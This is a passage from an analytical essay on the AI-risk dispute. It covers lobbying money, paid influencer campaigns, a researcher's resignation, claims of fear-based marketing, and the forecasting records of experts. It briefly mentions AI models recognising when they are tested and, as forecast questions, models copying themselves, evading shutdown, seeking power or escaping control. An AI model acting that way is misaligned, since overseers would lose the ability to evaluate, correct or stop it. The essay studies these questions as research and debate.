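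The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress in New York. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. If the two counts are comparable, Public First's network spent the remaining $13 million or so supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later also called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

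By October Leading the Future was in trouble. It reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. An aide to the investor Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted giving. Meanwhile the newer safety committees were raising money, and Public First gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long championed AI safety laws. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose reporting reportedly helped provoke the complaints from OpenAI's staff, so they are not detached observers.

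The published figures are also inconsistent. If Leading the Future had received $125 million and paid out about $52 million, as Koltai reports, it should have had about $73 million left, but Hashim and Irwin put the cash held by the group and its affiliates at a little over $20 million. Some donors may not yet have paid what they promised.

### The influencer posts

Paid posts on social media are harder to trace than election spending. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that a marketing firm called Urban Legend had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles about AI, most of which favoured the industry. The conclusion rests on a chain of clues:

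1. The influencers' links passed through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article.
2. *Wired* magazine had identified an Urban Legend web address in 2022, and links from that address used the same tracker.
3. Many of the tracked links also carried a tag naming Urban Legend as the source of the visitor.
4. A copy of the firm's terms from 2023 says that it pays influencers when people respond to their links, for example by clicking or signing up.
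5. So Urban Legend probably paid for these posts.

This is good evidence that the firm ran the campaigns, but much weaker evidence about who hired it. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. The connection to Innovation Council Action is less direct and rests partly on campaigns that promoted articles by one of its advisers. Several posts supported sales of Nvidia's chips to China, which would benefit Nvidia, but this does not prove that Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

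The posts were also mostly about other matters. The most common claims were that Anthropic and OpenAI are too "woke" and that the Trump administration's policy on chips is right. Some posts attacked "AI doomers", but three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI, so the firm's clients may also have included safety campaigners.

Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, has publicly argued for taking AI risk seriously, so he and his colleagues have a reason to look harder for campaigns on the industry's side. Readers can allow for this because Model Republic published its data and explained how it traced the links. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes another case, which Johnston investigated in April 2026. A supposed reporter emailed loaded questions to Nathan Calvin, a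 lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, and accidentally included the headline of the article he was meant to be researching. Johnston concluded that an AI had probably written the email.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. More than 100 million people saw the post within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million.

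Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Cascades can spread both true and false claims. The public had also turned against data centres during 2026, so Coxon's readers were more inclined than Leike's to think badly of AI companies.

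Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, how long he had been there and that employees own none of their shares until they have stayed for six months. He could have waited two more months, kept the shares and published the same warning. Someone who cared mainly about money would probably have waited, so his timing is good evidence that he meant what he said.

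Coxon's warning would be stronger evidence if he had no other interests. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. They would lose value if his warning led to strict regulation, but might gain value if frightening talk attracts investors. He also became famous, and has said he hopes to do public work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

A statement against interest shows what the speaker believes, and Coxon's belief was largely a forecast. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would force companies to "cut corners". Volunteering a fact that weakened his story is another sign of honesty. He also reported that AI models often recognise when researchers are testing them, a claim other researchers can check.

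Several colleagues still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly backed his warning, and the safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They risked their employer's displeasure, which suggests they were sincere. But people who work together on AI safety influence one another's views, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement from strangers would be.

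**The claim that safety campaigners orchestrated it.** The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was a longstanding "doomer" who took jobs at AI companies and chose his moment to go public. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology. Newspeak House has reportedly received grants linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with available resources and counts AI among its main concerns. Goertzel also repeats a report that Moskovitz's foundation gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, though he says public records no longer confirm it. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

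If Coxon was worried about AI before he joined the industry, his warning is more likely to be sincere. Goertzel himself says it seems heartfelt. But the warning would then be weaker evidence about AI, because Coxon would not have reached his view by seeing something alarming inside a company. Goertzel has an interest as well, since he has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI and opposes halting that work.

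The news site Pirate Wires reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) that DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent safety campaigners, booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said that he was not working with outside organisations. The article relies on unnamed sources. The site's founder, Mike Solana, has worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

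Using a publicist is weak evidence of orchestration because anyone who suddenly receives hundreds of interview requests may need one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of sincere people in Coxon's position would accept such help, and 95% of people fronting a planned campaign would. Using a publicist then multiplies the odds of a planned campaign by only about 1.4 (95 ÷ 70). A false denial would matter more because it would count against Coxon's honesty. Whether his denial was false depends on when the firm became involved.

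One of Pirate Wires' sources made the more serious allegation that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, another well-known campaigner, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If true, this would show that campaigners knew about the resignation beforehand and planned to use it, but not that anyone paid Coxon to resign or told him what to say. It would also have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

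**The claim that industry organised the backlash.** *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 25 September 2026) described a surge of attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, and sorted those from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz or the White House, and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

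The ties are good evidence that people with an interest in light regulation amplified the backlash. The timing is much weaker evidence of coordination, since honest critics would also have answered such a widely discussed post. Johnston selected accounts because they were spreading the attacks. He did not analyse safety campaigners' posts in the same way, and doing so might have revealed a similar surge among people with ties to one another. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that some of the busiest critics had no known connection to the industry.

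### Do companies use fear as marketing?

Some critics of the AI industry think that the companies themselves spread the fear of extinction. In Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies harms from automated decisions, compares this with the cigarette executives' meeting at the Plaza Hotel. The cigarette companies asked for more research into a present harm. AI companies, he argues, talk about a future one instead. His argument, with a conclusion that critics sometimes draw from it, runs like this:

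1. The heads of AI companies warn that AI could wipe out humanity.
2. The warnings help the companies by distracting politicians from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and by making the companies seem like the only people who can control the technology.
3. The executives do not behave as if they believed the warnings.
4. So they issue the warnings because doing so is useful.
5. So the danger is not real.

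In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written for Obsolete in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined what technology executives had said about AI risk. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned of extinction. The heads of the largest technology companies would also have had reason to encourage fear if it helped sell AI, but among them only Elon Musk had clearly given such a warning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought them overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had perhaps gained more from AI than any other, said he had never worried about the technology.

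A reader's comment under Lovely's article suggests that companies selling access to secret models can benefit from the idea that powerful AI is too dangerous to give away, while companies that rely on freely shared software would suffer from it. The argument that AI companies profit from talk of danger may therefore still apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, even though it doesn't hold for the whole industry.

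Kayser-Bril points to Europe to show that the warnings were useful. In 2023, while politicians were negotiating the European Union's AI Act, Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. This sequence fits his theory but does not prove that one event caused the other. The final Act also kept its rules on discrimination and gave the makers of the most powerful models additional duties.

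In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on advanced AI, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition counts against the theory that they want strict rules to shut out smaller competitors. It fits better with Kayser-Bril's version, in which they want people to discuss extinction instead of passing laws.

The charge that executives act as if they did not believe their own warnings is partly fair. Musk signed the call for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. But someone can believe AI is dangerous and still build it if they think a less careful rival will otherwise build it first. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on. That reasoning may be self-serving, but a person who uses it is not necessarily lying about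 the danger.

Lovely's best evidence about motives comes from before the companies had much to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more reassuring as OpenAI grew, and in 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. If he had been using fear to sell, we would expect him to have used it more once he had products and investors. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation made founders more cautious about what they said.

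That trend has since reversed. By September 2026 Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had all endorsed finding ways to control the pace of AI development, while voters and politicians were demanding action. Public opinion may considerably influence what executives say now, so their early statements are a better guide to what they believe.

Even if every executive who warns about AI were cynical, the danger could still be real. Bengio stayed in academia when many of his colleagues joined technology companies, and he reached a similar conclusion. He now leads a non-profit, LawZero, which has received money from safety donors, but he was warning about catastrophe before LawZero existed.

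David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get regulation that suited it. The following month he claimed that money from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of philanthropists had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

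Many other differences between the two countries could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise. Lichtenberg's figures support him, since 77% of Americans in one 2026 survey were worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. Sacks thinks the fear leads to regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks companies use it to avoid regulation.

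### How the campaigns differ from tobacco's

The main positions in the AI dispute are older than the campaigns. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI, and brought researchers, including LeCun, to back his case. Russell published his warning the same year. Leading the Future was founded only in 2025. Donors on both sides could find experts who already agreed with them.

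Sincere scientists took part in the tobacco dispute too. Berkson criticised the smoking studies only after the cigarette companies had begun their campaign, but he relied on a statistical problem that he had described in 1946. After 1964 few experts agreed with him, and the companies could make smoking look like an open question only by hiding this. AI researchers today, by contrast, do disagree about extinction. Interested parties can still manufacture doubt by exaggerating that disagreement to delay regulation, and a paid post that dismisses all concern as a cult may do so.

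The evidence about private beliefs also differs between tobacco and AI. Cigarette executives publicly denied that smoking was dangerous while accepting in private that it was. An employee at one leading AI company told Lovely that the people there who warn of extinction are usually just as worried in private. The employee is a single unnamed source, but the claim fits Coxon's account and what his colleagues said under their own names.

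OpenAI's conduct comes closest to the tobacco pattern. In July 2026 its chief scientist signed a warning that AI development could outrun human control. Meanwhile its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, which OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had helped to found. But people within a company can honestly disagree, and OpenAI employees helped to make Brockman withdraw his $25 million. The company's conduct is therefore much weaker evidence of bad faith than a memo in which one executive admits what he denies in public.

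Observers also learned about these conflicts much sooner than in the tobacco dispute, where smokers waited decades to read the cigarette companies' files. Election filings identified Leading the Future's donors while its campaign was still under way, and Model Republic traced the influencer posts after little more than a year. But Build American AI and Innovation Council Action can keep their donors secret indefinitely, and no court has yet forced an AI company to open its internal records on the scale that Minnesota required of the cigarette companies.

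## Forecasts and track records in the AI dispute

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the venture capital firms behind Leading the Future, argues that warnings of extinction from AI are not science. He makes the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a manifesto the firm published on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and complains that the people giving the warnings mostly reply that nobody can prove extinction won't happen.

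He is right about extinction, because nobody would be left to record that the warning was correct. Survival does count against the people who gave the warning, but often only slightly. Suppose one expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% and another put it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, the first gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the result favours the second expert by a factor of only 1.05. If the first expert had said 80%, the factor would be about 5.

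The steps that might lead to extinction are easier to test than extinction itself. Concerned experts expect AI to outperform people, to pursue goals its developers did not intend, and to resist attempts to stop it. Each step could produce evidence before any catastrophe, and forecasters can estimate when that evidence will appear and how likely it is. Andreessen's questions also apply to sceptics. Their prediction that people will keep control of AI has no deadline, so no one can ever confirm it.

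### Forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasts that researchers have scored so far concern how quickly AI improves. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI or other threats to humanity, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events. They had four months to discuss the risks and were given incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

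Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have been settled, including four about AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
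| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were too cautious, but the superforecasters were more so. Each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. Multiplying these factors gives about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same surprise about language models.

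Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple forecast of no change. They were also far too hopeful about some green technology, and their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times too high.

An earlier contest, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result for AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

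Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, as was Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd says that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The results suit his case, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but the misses are large enough that another scorer would probably reach the same broad conclusion.

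Since 2025 the Institute has also surveyed a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. But most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

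In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

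### Predictions by named experts

Some of Yann LeCun's predictions have been clearly wrong. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

In 2023 LeCun gave a more general argument that language models were bound to fail at long answers. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

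P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model could never recover from a mistake, an error rate of 0.1% per token would make a 5,000-token answer right less than 1% of the time. But current models often correct their mistakes, which is one reason they can finish tasks that take a person hours.

LeCun has also been right. In 2024 he rejected Elon Musk's prediction that AI would soon be smarter than any single human, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the version of Musk's prediction due by the end of 2025 as missed. It is too early to judge LeCun's January 2025 prediction that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system.

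Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million on the same prediction. Musk did not accept, but Marcus was right. In March 2024, Marcus also predicted that the year would bring several models as good as GPT-4, price wars, no huge advance and no fix for the false statements that models generate. That was largely correct. His best-known claim, in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, has held up poorly. Marcus replies that recent systems succeed partly by using the kind of symbolic tools he had recommended, such as running computer code. But he had set no date or measurement for the claim, so he and his critics can still dispute whether he was right.

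Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is easier to judge. They chose ten tasks, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, making a Nobel-calibre discovery and converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. To expect to break even at these odds, Marcus needs to believe there is only a 9% chance that AI will fall short, while Brundage needs to be 91% sure that it will succeed. The bet is therefore much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's doubts.

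Experts concerned about AI risk have also made forecasts that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks both as missed. Amodei was right about the direction but too early, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

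The tracker had settled only five forecasts by August 2026, and four were wrong. This seems to contradict Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated AI, but the tracker, by its own description, logs "the loudest public predictions", and cautious forecasts rarely make people famous. An observer would therefore conclude from headlines that experts exaggerate, but from surveys that they underestimate AI.

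Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records among those concerned about AI risk. In a 2021 essay about the years to 2026, he anticipated models that reason in steps and American limits on chip exports. But he also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened to nearly that extent.

Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. He and his co-authors expected AI agents to score 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by the middle of 2025, and the best scores that summer were about 75%. When they graded their 2025 predictions, they estimated that measured progress had been roughly two thirds as fast as in the scenario. Its most important forecasts are not yet due. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team now expects the main milestones slightly sooner than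 it did in its previous update. One milestone is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

Two experts who are concerned about AI risk also made different forecasts about the mathematical olympiad. Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is the most likely result of building superhuman AI, gave it at least 16%. AI reached gold standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two. This is some evidence that he had the better view of how suddenly AI would improve, but it does not show whether anyone can control AI.

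### Why speed is weak evidence about danger

An expert can be right about the pace of AI and wrong about the risk, because the risk also depends on whether people keep control and whether they could recover from a failure. In an earlier invented example, a concerned expert gave the three parts of the argument 90%, 60% and 60%, and a sceptic gave them 50%, 10% and 20%. Suppose rapid progress convinces both that AI will certainly outperform people, and neither changes the other two estimates:

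| | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32% | 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| Sceptical expert | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1% | 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

The sceptic's estimate has doubled but is still tiny, and the gap between the two estimates has grown from 31 percentage points to 34. Faster progress hardly weakens the sceptic's case if the main reason for calm was that engineers will keep control, but it weakens the case much more if the only reason was that capable AI was a long way off.

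The tournament provides some evidence for this. The Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were.

In the spring 2026 panel, superforecasters expected human-level AI slightly earlier than experts did (a median of 2047 against 2050). They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Yet 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years would be positive, compared with 58% of the experts, so expecting faster progress doesn't always mean expecting more harm. These figures don't measure catastrophic risk, because people can expect a good outcome on average and still fear a small chance of disaster.

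Some sceptical arguments depend more than others on how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on organisations adopting AI slowly enough to find its faults in less important roles first. If companies gave AI agents control of important systems within months of the agents' release, that argument would be much weaker, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

### The adversarial collaboration

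In the Institute's 2023 discussions, eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the 2022 tournament who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants, so this group may not represent AI researchers generally.

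The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant held a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. They did this well, so their disagreement is unlikely to have come from misunderstanding the arguments.

The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed close to 0.1%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but debate had little to do with this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had, they said, begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics also disliked being described as unworried, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

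The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might move one side or both, and made forecasts on the most promising. For each crux, a participant estimated how likely it was to happen by 2030 and how likely catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then worked out what that person must believe if it did not happen, from this identity:

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux)

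The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
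| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake began 22.7 points apart. The finding would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Without the finding, the gap would narrow to 19.2. If we take 22% as a compromise between their forecasts of how likely the finding is, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best question anyone came up with would therefore be expected to remove only about one point of the disagreement by 2030.

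Faster progress in AI was a surprisingly poor crux. The sceptics put the chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030 at 20%, and the concerned group put it at 10%. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but by the sceptics' figures this should hardly change their view of the danger. Whether AI could write successful apps and academic review articles on its own made no difference to the median participant's estimate in either group. These results are what we would expect if the two groups disagreed mainly about control. Both thought AI would very likely exceed human performance at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group.

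For each side, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics would pay most attention to superforecasters, and the concerned group to five named safety researchers. This is reasonable if those people follow the evidence closely, but it means an observer should not count each new convert as independent evidence.

The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025). Koçak and colleagues conclude that the project, like their own podcast study, points to a disagreement about forecasts and causes rather than about moral values.

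### Where the two sides' odds differ

Several of the cruxes have a deadline of 2030, so observers can still use them. The forecasts are each group's median from 2023, with the concerned group first in each pair. Participants might give different odds today.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
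| Developers disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, more in the second | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% |
| The computing power needed for the best score on a major test falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
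| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The American government requires testing of AI before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% |

If the evaluators report a positive finding by 2030, the result would favour the concerned group's expectations over the sceptics' by 25 to 1. If they don't, it would favour the sceptics' expectations by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1, because the concerned group also thought a positive finding by then was unlikely.

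The last column is less reliable. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% in an earlier ten-minute forecast on the two deadly events, but 17% when participants spent about an hour on the question. With only eleven people in a group, a few changed answers can move the median a long way.

The concerned group also gave a 43% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that human-level AI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

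Forecasting Bostrom's opinion at least produces a clear answer, though it may seem strange. Measuring AI progress directly is difficult. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) found no single benchmark that could fairly compare models over time, so it asked about the judgement of an imaginary panel of experts. Relying on opinions also causes problems. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected that one survey question had asked panellists to predict what other panellists would say rather than what would happen.

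### What would vindicate each side

Dissenters are vindicated only when the evidence persuades most experts, which takes more than a few successful forecasts. Sceptics such as LeCun, who doubt that language models can reach human ability, could be vindicated fairly soon. If progress in language models stalled by 2030 and a different kind of system replaced them, most researchers would probably accept that LeCun had been right about the technology, but they would still not know whether the new systems were safe.

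The forecast of sceptics who expect control of AI to hold would take longer to test. AI would have to do most research, planning and management for years, with wide freedom to act, while its failures stayed small and reversible. The evidence would be especially convincing if safety researchers then lowered their own risk estimates because they understood why the systems behaved well. The concerned group gave a similar answer in 2023. Its median estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall to 2% if experts it trusted agreed on a way, in principle, to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

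A few quiet years would be much weaker evidence for the sceptics, because the median concerned participant did not expect AI to displace humans until 2045. Quiet years count more against people who give short deadlines. If someone gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years and it doesn't happen, the odds against that forecast should rise by a factor of about three. A warning that AI "might" kill everyone by 2030 can't be scored this way because it gives no odds.

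Concerned experts could be vindicated without a catastrophe if evaluators found that AI could escape shutdown, or if an AI took control of something important and its developers could not regain control for months. Either event would vindicate the claim that the risk is substantial if it changed sceptics' minds, but it would not show that 50% had been a better estimate than 10%. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool here because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. It gives the example of a die that you know has a star on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Better evidence about AI might narrow such a range and settle part of the dispute without proving anyone's exact figure right.

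Precautions make it harder to tell whose forecast was right. One participant in the 2023 project compared warnings about AI to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Programmers spent years fixing the fault, very little went wrong, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. If governments regulate AI and no disaster follows, concerned experts could say the rules worked, while sceptics could say there was nothing to prevent.

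Forecasters could reduce that ambiguity by giving separate odds in advance for a world with strict rules and one without. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions like these as an unsolved challenge. They are hard to score because only one of the two worlds will exist. Comparing companies or countries with different rules would help for smaller accidents, but not if an AI escaped everyone's control, because countries would be harmed whatever their rules.
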